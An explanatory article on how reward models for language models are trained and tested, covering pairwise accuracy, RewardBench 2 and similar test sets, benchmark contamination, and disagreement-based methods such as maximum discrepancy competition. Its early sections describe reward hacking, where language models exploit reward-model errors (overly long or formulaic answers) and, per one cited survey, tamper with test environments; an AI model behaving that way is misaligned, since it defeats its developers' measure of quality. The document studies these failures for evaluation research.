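# Testing reward models on the cases where they disagree

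## What a reward model is and how it is scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number meant to express how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, use that number in training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over into the language model, so developers have good reason to test a reward model before they rely on it.

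*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of a response pair, which is two answers to the same prompt that are to be compared. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The language model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The second answer was preferred. If a reward model gives the Zuma answer 1.2 and the Ramaphosa answer 3.0, its margin on the pair is the first score minus the second, or −1.8. A negative margin means that the reward model scored the second answer higher.

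Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains this construction with code.

### Training on response pairs

Nobody knows the correct score for an answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and they find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. So developers collect pairs of answers, have people or automatic methods mark the better one in each pair, and fit the reward model to those marks.

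The bridge between marks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With s1 and s2 as the scores of the first and second answer, it reads:

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A margin of 1 gives 0.73, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. The loss for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen answer and 2.13 for a margin of 2 in favour of the rejected answer. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, so large margins in the wrong direction get most of the correction.

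The same formula is also used to rank language models in chatbot arenas, where people compare the answers of competing models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this use with reward modelling. In an arena, each language model is a player with one strength to estimate, and the 130 models in the arena data the paper cites had played over 26,000 matches each on average. In reward modelling, each player is a single answer to a single prompt. It typically plays once, and the reward model must also score answers that have never played.

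An evaluator can also use the arena method to rank reward models, by recording which of two models was right on each pair of answers, counting wins and losses over many pairs, and fitting a ranking to the counts. In this case, s1 and s2 are the strengths of two reward models rather than the scores of two answers.

### What the score does in use

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and update the language model to raise its average score.

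Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a language model that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists a newer stage that applies reinforcement learning to tasks with verifiable answers, and he says RLHF mostly helps with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Learned reward models are therefore difficult to test, because they are most useful where no program can check the answer.

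A simpler use, best-of-N, involves no further training. The developer draws N answers to one prompt from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The drawback is that the model must generate N answers for every one delivered. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also describes rejection sampling, in which developers rank sampled answers in the same way and use the best as training data.

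All of these uses search for high scores, which also turns up responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it overrates long answers. This flaw may have little effect when it compares a random pair of responses. But among sixteen candidates, one is likely to be long and mediocre, and it may well get the highest score. Reinforcement learning can go further and train the language model to produce long, mediocre answers regularly.

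This is reward hacking, where the reward goes up because the language model's answers exploit errors in the reward model, while their real quality stays flat or falls. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, found that summarisation models became too terse when trained for factual consistency and too wordy when trained for summary quality, and that assistant models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses the term more broadly to also include exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the environment that runs the test. Only the exploitation of a learned reward concerns reward models directly.

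### Pairwise accuracy, on four pairs

The standard score for a reward model is pairwise accuracy: the share of labelled response pairs on which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Tossing a coin yields 50%. (RewardBench 2, a fixed test set, mostly sets one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing there yields 25%.)

Here is an invented example with a test set of four pairs and two reward models, A and B. The preferred answer comes first in each pair, so a positive margin is correct.

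| Pair | What the prompt asks for | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A historical date | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | A calculation | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | An answer in one sentence | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | Advice before an exam | +0.5 | +0.8 |

A is right on pairs 1, 2 and 4, and B is right on pairs 1, 3 and 4. Both score 75%, so they would tie on a leaderboard. But a developer who trained a mathematics tutor on B's scores would have a problem because of B's error on pair 2, which A gets right.

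Both reward models get pairs 1 and 4 right, so these pairs cancel in the comparison, as would any pair that both got wrong. In general, A's accuracy minus B's on the same test set equals (the number of pairs only A gets right minus the number only B gets right) divided by the size of the set. Pairs on which A and B choose the same answer don't affect the difference. If they chose the same answer on 9,500 of 10,000 pairs, only the other 500 labels would help show which model is better.

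Cases where two reward models agree also help measure how good either one is. Two models that both overrate long answers will agree on many wrong choices, and searching for disagreements between them will not find those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging over several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not correct the errors that all of them shared.

Such ties also occur in practice. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds: five separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned five times. At the largest of the three sizes, accuracy on held-out pairs of Reddit-post summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of sixteen answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

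Two random picks from sixteen answers would differ about 94% of the time, so that figure still implies that the reward models had a lot in common. Some of the differing picks were presumably between answers with nearly equal scores. But near-ties probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the winning answers significantly lower than the reward model that had picked them, and lower than other reward models from the same pretraining run as that one.

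### Scores without a common scale

Reward models score on different scales, so a point from one is not equivalent to a point from another. This makes it harder to compare the size of disagreements as well as their direction, which is an obvious next step if disagreement is informative.

Part of this follows from the training formula, which contains only the difference s2 − s1. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the training data cannot determine where zero lies. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Margins are unaffected because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

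The margins between scores depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every margin changes the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula, so in principle the training data determine the scale. However, best-of-N selection does not depend on this scale. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and that any transformation of its scores that preserves their order works equally well for choosing among answers.

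Reward models differ widely in both the average and the spread of their scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available reward models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Over the tokens that all ten shared, the models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. The variances ranged from below 0.001 to about 12. One point is therefore less than a third of a standard deviation for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and more than thirty standard deviations for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. These were one-token answers to one odd prompt, so the spreads on ordinary answers may differ, but they are very unlikely to be the same across models.

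The toy set shows what goes wrong if an evaluator ignores this. The margins of A and B differ most on pair 2 (by 3.0) and pair 3 (by 2.5), the two pairs on which they choose different answers. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten leaves its choices and accuracy unchanged, but the difference becomes 13.0 on pair 1, where both models are right, and 11.5 on pair 3. The measure now ranks pair 1 as more contentious than pair 3, even though A and B agree on pair 1.

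Any method that compares margins across reward models must first put them on a common scale. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PMDC, a method for testing reward models where they disagree. The paper rescales each reward model's scores so that its lowest score in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Pairwise accuracy doesn't need this rescaling. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking at three things instead of the raw score: accuracy on held-out pairs, the behaviour of the resulting language model, and calibration, meaning whether answers with a predicted 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time.

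### Labels, judges and new prompts

Measuring accuracy requires labels. Human annotators are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a general-purpose language model as a judge. They show it the prompt with both answers and ask which is better. This judge sees both answers together and returns a verdict in text, whereas a standard reward model scores one answer at a time and returns a number.

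Judges have their own biases, such as position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues guarded against it by presenting each pair of answers to their judge, Google's PaLM 2, in both orders, sampling eight verdicts per order and taking the majority. Malik and colleagues had two language models check factual answers independently and kept a label only where the two agreed. Such precautions make automatic labelling more expensive because they multiply the number of calls to the judge.

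A reward model in use has to rank answers to prompts that its developers never saw. Its ability to do this correctly is called generalisation to unseen prompts. Old test prompts measure this ability badly if they, or prompts very similar to them, are in the training data. For this reason, about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users.

The answers also change during RLHF, as the language model produces text increasingly unlike the text in the original preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues tracked a summarisation model through RLHF, their reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its outputs, especially where the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. High accuracy on pairs collected beforehand therefore gives limited assurance that a reward model will rank these later outputs correctly.

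New response pairs are easy to produce. A thousand prompts with five answers each yield 10,000 pairs, and reward models can score every answer automatically. Judgements of which answer in a pair is better are scarce. Luo and colleagues start with the smallest case, two reward models and a budget for judging a single pair, and then extend it to larger budgets and more reward models. In every case, the evaluator must choose which pairs to judge within a limited budget.

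## The case for fixed, annotated test sets

An evaluator with a limited judging budget can spend it once, on a fixed test set. The evaluator collects prompts and answers, establishes which answers are correct, and publishes everything. Anyone can then score any reward model against the set without paying for more judgements. The best case for this approach is RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

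Anyone who doubts a label in a fixed, annotated test set can look up the item and judge for themselves. Every reward model faces the same prompts, so none can score higher because it got easier ones. Testing is also quick, with RewardBench 2 taking about eight minutes for an average reward model with 8 billion parameters. Results stay comparable over time as well. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) appeared more than a year after RewardBench 2 and still uses the same 1,865 prompts.

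Published test sets with verifiable labels also improved on earlier tests. According to *RewardBench* (2024), developers had been testing reward models on held-out parts of their preference data. Annotators disagreed so often on these data that accuracy could not rise above 60 to 70%, so a score of 65% might mean that a reward model was mediocre or close to perfect. The response pairs in *RewardBench* instead had "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one answer, such as a bug in a program or a false statement.

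### How the labels are made

Malik and colleagues started RewardBench 2 with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after further filtering and manual checks. Most of these are unreleased user questions from WildChat, which collects chatbot conversations with users' consent. In five of the six domains, a reward model gets the point only if it scores the one correct answer above all three wrong ones.

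| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | Agreement of two language-model judges |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the wrong result | Majority vote among sampled answers |
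| Safety | 450 | It complies where it should refuse | Written rubrics, applied by GPT-4o |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The way the wrong answers were produced |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong where several answers are right | Manual construction |

For factuality, Malik and colleagues collected both ordinary answers and answers from models they had told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed.

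A program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u, but an answer that obeys this rule may be worse in other ways. The team took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model so that their general quality would be similar. It also dropped constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

In mathematics, several strong models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A small language model then compared the answers with that reference. Both steps produced errors, so the team checked every item by hand. The team also checked every safety item by hand, and left out types of request where people disagree about what a model should do.

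The focus domain has the weakest guarantee. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompt are used as wrong answers to the original. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of the wrong answers discusses the bomb's effect on post-war international relations. Malik and colleagues checked that this method works but did not check each item. Focus is the largest domain, and the four domains in which people checked every item make up about 48% of the set.

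### Questions with several right answers

The ties domain covers prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and give correct answers such as red and green similar scores.

Its score combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second checks whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the margin between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

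Suppose reward model C scores the correct answers red, green and violet at 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1, and the wrong answer, brown, at 1.0. The lowest correct answer is 2.1 points above brown, and the correct answers are at most 0.9 apart, so C passes both tests. Reward model D scores red at 6.0, green at 3.0, violet at 2.0 and brown at 1.5. D also ranks every correct answer above brown, but the lowest is only 0.5 points above it and the correct answers are up to 4.0 apart, so D fails the second test.

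In training, D would reward a language model far more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet. The language model might then learn to answer "red" every time. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this problem, because D scores the correct answer above the wrong one in every pair. The second test also works for reward models with different scales, since it compares margins only within one model.

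The overall RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of the six domain scores. This gives the 102 ties prompts as much weight as the 495 focus prompts, so each ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each focus prompt.

### Why scores fell by 20 points

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. For example, *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1 on the first set and 76.5 on the second.

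Part of this drop comes from comparing the correct answer with three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that beats each wrong answer 95.1% of the time would beat all three 86% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably occur together, since all three comparisons involve the same correct answer, which would make the loss smaller. The change in format therefore explains at most about nine of the 18.6 points, and the rest presumably comes from harder material. This estimate is rough because the two sets also cover different domains.

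The lower scores matter because the best models already score near the maximum on the first RewardBench. The *RewardBench* page in Stanford AIMS's database of benchmark results lists the test as saturated, meaning that it cannot separate those models well.

In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score on RewardBench 2, at 84.1. It scores 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety, so these domains are close to saturation too, but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. A model may have beaten it since, as Wizwand's *Reward modeling* page, which aggregates benchmark results, lists a score of 92.1 without the model's name.

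Huang and colleagues report a score of 74.5 for the same Skywork model on RewardBench 2, almost ten points lower than Malik and colleagues do. Most of the other scores in the two papers match, so the discrepancy is probably a mistake. Anyone with the published data and the model can find out in a few minutes which number is right, which is a strength of fixed test sets.

### Varied preferences and long answers

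RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer is correct. But two correct answers can suit different users, and a good reward model should give the higher score to the one that fits the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this ability with a fixed set of 1,097 instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each instance, language models wrote four answers to one question in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then given a new prompt, worded so that this answer would fit best. In one instance, about the definition of armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy answer goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether a reward model keeps its ranking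 when only the wording changes.

With this design, every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ranked the four answers the same way for every prompt would score exactly 25% at picking the best of four, and 50% on pairs. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested reached about 49% and 70%, so even that model often failed to adapt its choice to the prompt.

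The labels are less certain than those for a mathematics problem, because they are correct only if the prompts that language models wrote actually favour one answer. Two other language models reviewed the instances, GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%.

Long-form RewardBench addresses another gap by testing long answers, which average around 3,000 tokens. It covers question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Its subsets add up to 1,584 instances, although the paper gives a total of 1,816. In mathematics, existing verification methods determined which answers were correct. For the other subsets, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than all three rejected ones.

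The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B had the best score, 74.9. GPT-4.1, a general language model that chose among the answers directly, came second with 74.6. They differed much more on some subsets. The Skywork model led by 87.5 to 58.0 on question answering, while GPT-4.1 led by 70.6 to 57.3 on answers from retrieved documents. Developers can see these differences because they know which subset each item belongs to.

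GPT-4o's results are less reassuring. When Huang and colleagues had a version of it pick the best of four answers without the criteria, it agreed with the labels on only 46.5% of the question-answering items and on fewer than 60% in each of the other three subsets that GPT-4o helped label. Perhaps the criteria and the check by Gemini made the labels much better than GPT-4o's unaided choices. But the labels may also depend heavily on how one prompts the judge. Publishing the labels lets others have people check a sample, but doesn't by itself settle the question.

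### What new prompts do not fix

Luo and colleagues, who developed PMDC as an alternative, object that fixed test sets cover too few kinds of prompts and answers. They argue that the human annotators often come from particular groups or work on narrow tasks, so their preferences may not represent people in general. Public test data also make it easier for developers to overfit, raising a model's score on the test without making it better at judging new answers.

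Additional test sets can reduce the coverage problem. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests legal answers, for example, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests research reports. Luo and colleagues concede that their pool has limited coverage of highly specialised and fast-changing fields, so a fixed set built by specialists may do better there. Still, a developer with an unusual application may find no suitable test set.

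RewardBench 2 limits annotator bias by favouring questions whose answers can be verified. As a result, it is a weaker test of how reward models judge tone, style and other matters of taste, for which developers rely on them most. Its scores correlate with the results of best-of-N selection, so the skills it tests are relevant to at least that use.

LMArena, which runs a platform where people compare chatbots, points out in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that language-model judges and artificial errors can introduce biases of their own. It adds that deliberately altered answers don't resemble the ones a reward model encounters in training. Malik and colleagues' own experiments partly support this. Reward models did worst on the factuality items when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, which suggests that artificial errors are easier to spot.

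*DeepResearch RewardBench* shows how evaluators can limit the problem. Its labels come mainly from scores by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, so it excludes both from the 19 models it tests, and people verified all the labels. PMDC has the same problem because it also relies on a language-model judge, and Luo and colleagues list the judge's biases among PMDC's limitations.

Overfitting is the objection that RewardBench 2 does not resolve, and the first RewardBench shows how easily it can happen. Nathan Lambert, who led that project, found that several top models had trained on data that overlapped with the test. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, which he posted under the username natolambert, lists matches that add up to 673, for a test of about 3,000 prompts. The script counted any shared run of seven words as a match, so some of the matches may be harmless.

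Test prompts can end up in training data by accident. The overlapping data was made by having a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, generate user requests from an empty conversation. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of the test prompts, which it then reproduced. Skywork, the dataset's developer, removed 4,957 overlapping pairs in its next release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

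The new prompts in RewardBench 2 prevented this kind of overlap at first, because hardly anyone could have trained on them before June 2025. But Malik and colleagues published the prompts with the correct answers, so later reward models can train on both. They also made sure that the prompts didn't appear in twenty widely used tests of language models. This decontamination keeps RewardBench 2 from predicting results on those tests merely by sharing their questions, but it doesn't protect against reward models that train on RewardBench 2 itself. Choosing among four answers instead of two is harder and leaves more room for improvement, but a model can memorise the right answer just as well in either format.

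There is some evidence of overfitting to other public test sets. JudgeBench, a test of language-model judges, has items that tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, removed this instruction and the repeated letters from 154 such items, which should make little difference to a reward model that recognises correct answers. Four Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. A fifth, trained on more data, fell from 80.5 to 66.9.

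A drop of 13.6 points is only about 21 items, and Wang himself says the result means gaming is possible but doesn't prove it. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table was also one of the four with the smaller losses. But Skywork had not released the training data, so outsiders could not check directly for overlap.

Developers can also overfit without training on any test data, by trying many training recipes and keeping the one with the best test score. Removing duplicates can't prevent this. Wang suggests keeping the data in some test sets private. That would make both kinds of overfitting harder, but outsiders could no longer inspect the labels or rerun the test.

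## The case for testing models where they disagree

The makers of a fixed test set can't know which models people will later compare on it, so they can't choose items on which two given models disagree. Many of the labels may therefore go to items where the two models agree, which don't help to rank them. An evaluator who starts with unlabelled items can instead run both models on a large pool, then label only the items where they disagree.

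The people who developed this approach describe it as falsification. To show that a model is right in general, an evaluator would need labels from everywhere the model might be used, but one counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong somewhere. Disagreements are a good place to look for counterexamples because, when two models give incompatible outputs, at least one is wrong whatever the label turns out to be. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls the principle "Model Falsification as Model Comparison" and treats the model that is harder to falsify as the better one.

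Every practical model is wrong somewhere, so this would not help an evaluator much if taken literally. Evaluators instead label a small number of strong disagreements and count which model gets more of them wrong.

Several fields use versions of this idea. In differential testing, programmers run the same input through two programs that should do the same job and inspect the cases where the outputs differ. Psychologists use the idea to choose experiments. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* describes a study of four models of how people judge their own confidence. The researchers simulated all four, tested people only under the conditions where the models' predictions differed most, and found differences between two models that had seemed to explain the behaviour equally well.

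### Images that one model rates alike

The version of this approach that led to reward-model testing comes from vision research. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compared models that predict how people perceive an image. MAD competition now means comparing models on the inputs where their outputs differ most.

Their introductory example has two models of the contrast between a square and its darker background. One subtracts the background's luminance from the square's, and the other divides that difference by the background's luminance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that luminance can range from 10 to 100, and that the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. The first model gives a contrast of 20 and the second gives 1.

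The evaluator can keep the difference at 20 and make the ratio as large and as small as possible. A background of 10 with a square of 30 has a ratio of 2, and a background of 80 with a square of 100 has a ratio of 0.25. The difference model rates these two images as equal in contrast, while the ratio model rates the first at eight times the second. If people can easily tell which image has more contrast, the difference model is wrong. The evaluator then fixes the ratio at 1 and varies the difference. The extreme images are 10 with 20 and 50 with 100, and a visible gap in contrast between them would be evidence against the ratio model.

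Nobody can work out the extreme images by hand for photographs, so Wang and Simoncelli had a computer search for them. They compared two measures of how badly an image departs from its original: mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared differences between pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares statistics of small patches. The program starts with a photograph plus random noise. It computes which change to the pixels would raise SSIM fastest, removes the part of that change that would alter MSE, takes a small step, and corrects any remaining drift in MSE. After many steps, it has an image with the highest SSIM it can find at that MSE. A second run searches for the lowest SSIM at the same MSE, and two more runs hold SSIM fixed while searching for the highest and lowest MSE.

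Wang and Simoncelli made 200 such pairs from ten photographs at ten noise levels, and five people, one of them an author, picked the better image in each pair. At low noise they could not tell the images apart. At medium and high noise they reliably saw a difference between images with equal MSE, which counts against MSE. Images with equal SSIM were harder to tell apart, and at high noise people disagreed about which was better, so SSIM did better overall. This was expected, because SSIM had already matched human ratings better than MSE on a database of 779 distorted images, but the new images also show what MSE's failure looks like. In one pair with equal MSE, one image looked very good and the other had lost many of the important structures in the scene.

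Sometimes the competition has no winner. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) ran it between a similarity measure built on neural networks and one that needs no training. Each exposed failures in the other, which suggests that combining them might work better.

The search can also get stuck before it reaches the most extreme image. If people see no difference between the resulting pair of images, that is only weak evidence for the model, because a better search might have found a counterexample. Any counterexample the search does find is still valid. Two practical limits are more serious. The search needs both models to be differentiable, so that a program can compute how each small change to the input affects the score. It can also produce highly unnatural images, and a failure on an image that no camera would ever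 take may not matter.

### Selecting from a pool

Ma, Duanmu and colleagues avoid both limits in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (2020) by searching a collection of existing images instead of making new ones. An earlier version appeared as *Group MAD Competition* in 2016. They compared 16 models of image quality on a collection of 4,744 photographs and 94,880 distorted versions of them. Like reward models, these models give each item a single score, and their scales are incompatible, so Ma and colleagues first mapped all scores onto a common 0 to 100 scale.

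One model then acts as the "defender". The evaluator sorts the pool into six levels by the defender's score, so the images within a level are about equally good according to that model. Another model acts as the "attacker", and the evaluator takes the images that the attacker scores highest and lowest in each level. People compare these two images. If they see a clear difference in the direction that the attacker predicted, the defender has failed. With every model in both roles, this gives 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 image pairs. A large part of the method's appeal is that a pool ten times larger would need no more human judgements.

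Each model gets one score for how well it exposes other models' errors (aggressiveness) and one for how well it withstands their attempts to expose its own (resistance). The two scores usually rise together, but Ma and colleagues point out that they can differ. A model that is accurate on most images but bad in a few rare situations would have high aggressiveness and low resistance.

A multi-scale version of SSIM ranked first. Most quality models based on machine learning did badly, although they had done very well on small labelled databases, and Ma and colleagues suspect overfitting. Ideally, testing on a large pool of new material would catch this kind of failure.

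They also ran the competition on a small database in which every image already had a human rating, which let them compare its ranking of the models with a ranking by ordinary prediction error. The two rankings correlated at about 0.95 (where 1 means the same order). But the competition's rankings on the small database and on the large pool correlated at only 0.62 for aggressiveness and 0.73 for resistance. So the choice of images changed the order of the models much more than the choice of method did. An evaluator who moves from a fixed set to a competition usually changes both at once, and can easily credit the method with an effect of the new images.

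### Image classifiers and the three outcomes

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to image classifiers and renamed it maximum discrepancy competition. A classifier outputs a label such as "chihuahua", so two classifiers either agree or disagree on an image. A large pool of images produces far too many disagreements to label, so the evaluator needs a way to tell large disagreements from small ones. For example, mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog is a smaller error than mistaking it for a watermelon.

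Wang and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific, to measure the size of a disagreement. The distance between two labels is the sum of the weights of the links on the shortest path between them. A link's weight is proportional to 2^(−l), where l is the depth of its more general end, so each level further down halves the weight. Paths that pass through very general concepts are therefore long. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church, which have little in common beyond being structures, are 0.0859 apart.

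Wang and colleagues started with 168,000 images from the photo site Flickr. For each pair of eleven classifiers, they selected the 30 images with the largest distance between the two predicted labels. They skipped images on which either classifier had a confidence below 0.8, and kept at most three with the same predicted label. Five graduate students then judged whether each of the resulting 1,650 images contained what one classifier named, and whether it contained what the other named. For each image, both classifiers could be right, only one, or neither.

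| Outcome | Share of images | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier is right | 53.5% | Which of the two did better on this image |
| Both are right | 32.9% | The image shows two things, such as guacamole and a mortar |
| Both are wrong | 13.6% | A weakness of each, but no winner |

The middle row shows that both outputs were correct on a third of the images, because photographs often contain more than one object. This contradicts the argument's assumption that two different outputs cannot both be correct. Including the cases where both were wrong, 46.5% of the labels did not identify a winner.

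Random images would probably have been worse, at least for good classifiers. The two most accurate ones misclassify about 15% and 16% of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard data set for this task. Even if they never misclassified the same image, exactly one of them would be right on only about 30% of a random sample, and the actual share is lower because their errors overlap.

The competition also separated classifiers that the usual test could not. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (73.36% and 73.31%), but VGG16BN finished ninth in the competition and ResNet34 finished last. VGG16BN also finished ahead of ResNet101, a larger version of ResNet34 with an accuracy of 77.37%. PNASNet-5-Large, third by ImageNet accuracy, finished seventh. Otherwise the order changed little, and the published ranks give a correlation of 0.87 with ImageNet accuracy (the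 paper reports 0.89).

A ranking like this is relative, so the best of eleven classifiers would come first even if all eleven were poor. Wang and colleagues warn that counterexamples mean less when the competitors are weak. They recommend using the competition alongside ordinary accuracy, as Wang and Simoncelli had for their version.

### Eight language models

Feng and colleagues applied the method to language models, which answer in text rather than with scores or labels. They measured disagreement by how similar two models' answers were. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the angle between the two lists gives their similarity. Human judges receive the prompts on which the two models' answers are least similar.

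Choosing only by this rule tends to produce many cases of the same kind. In a trial with writing tasks, four of the ten selected prompts were about poetry. Ten labels would then partly test the same weakness four times. Feng and colleagues therefore added a diversity term and selected prompts one at a time, taking as the next prompt the x that minimises

M(f_i(x), f_j(x)) + λ · M(x, I)

Here f_i(x) and f_j(x) are the two models' answers to prompt x, M is the similarity of two texts, I is the set of prompts already selected for these two models, and λ sets how much diversity counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. One prompt has an answer similarity of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90 to the prompts already selected, so its total is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05. Another has an answer similarity of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30 to the selected prompts, so its total is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. The evaluator takes the second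 prompt because its total is lower, even though its answers differ less. With the diversity term, the ten writing prompts covered almost entirely separate tasks.

The experiment compared eight models in science, mathematics, writing and programming. For each field, language models generated a pool of 30,000 prompts from existing questions. Feng and colleagues selected ten prompts per field for each pair of models, which gave 1,120 comparisons in total. Thirteen postgraduates chose the better answer or declared a tie. A tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, so the three possible outcomes are the same as in the classifier study.

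Feng and colleagues used these choices to rank the models with the Elo rating system, which is also used in chess. Elo predicts each result from the two models' current ratings, using the Bradley-Terry formula with powers of ten and a scale of 400 points. It then adjusts both ratings according to how far the result differed from the prediction. In this study, a model gained two points for beating an equally rated one. Since Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, Feng and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 random resamples of the results.

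GPT-4-Turbo came first with 1132 points, followed by Gemini-Pro with 1107, and Vicuna-13B came last with 894. These models are long out of date, but their ranking is still worth checking against that of Chatbot Arena, a public site that used far more human comparisons. The top five were in the same order in both rankings, and only the order of the last three differed.

The most direct evidence for the method is a comparison with random selection on mathematics questions. Feng and colleagues ranked seven models by their accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and treated that ranking as correct. Their method reproduced it except for the order of the last two models, whose accuracies were 13.5% and 11.3%. Random selection placed OpenChat-3.5 fifth, although it has the second-highest accuracy. The published ranks give correlations with the GSM8K order of 0.96 for the method and 0.79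 for random selection. This was one comparison in one field, and another random draw might have done better. The method also needed more labels than the paper's phrase "just 10 optimally selected samples" suggests, because it uses ten samples for each pair of models, and seven models make 21 pairs.

Dissimilar answers are also an uncertain sign of disagreement. Two short stories can have nothing in common and be equally good, whereas two different results for the same sum cannot both be right. In the writing field, most of the selected prompts were open-ended tasks like story writing, and people tended to prefer the longer, more detailed answer. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 455 words, while those of ChatGLM3-6B, which came last in writing, averaged 221. The selection may have favoured prompts that give a writer the most freedom over prompts on which one of the models fails.

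### Disagreement as a guide to training

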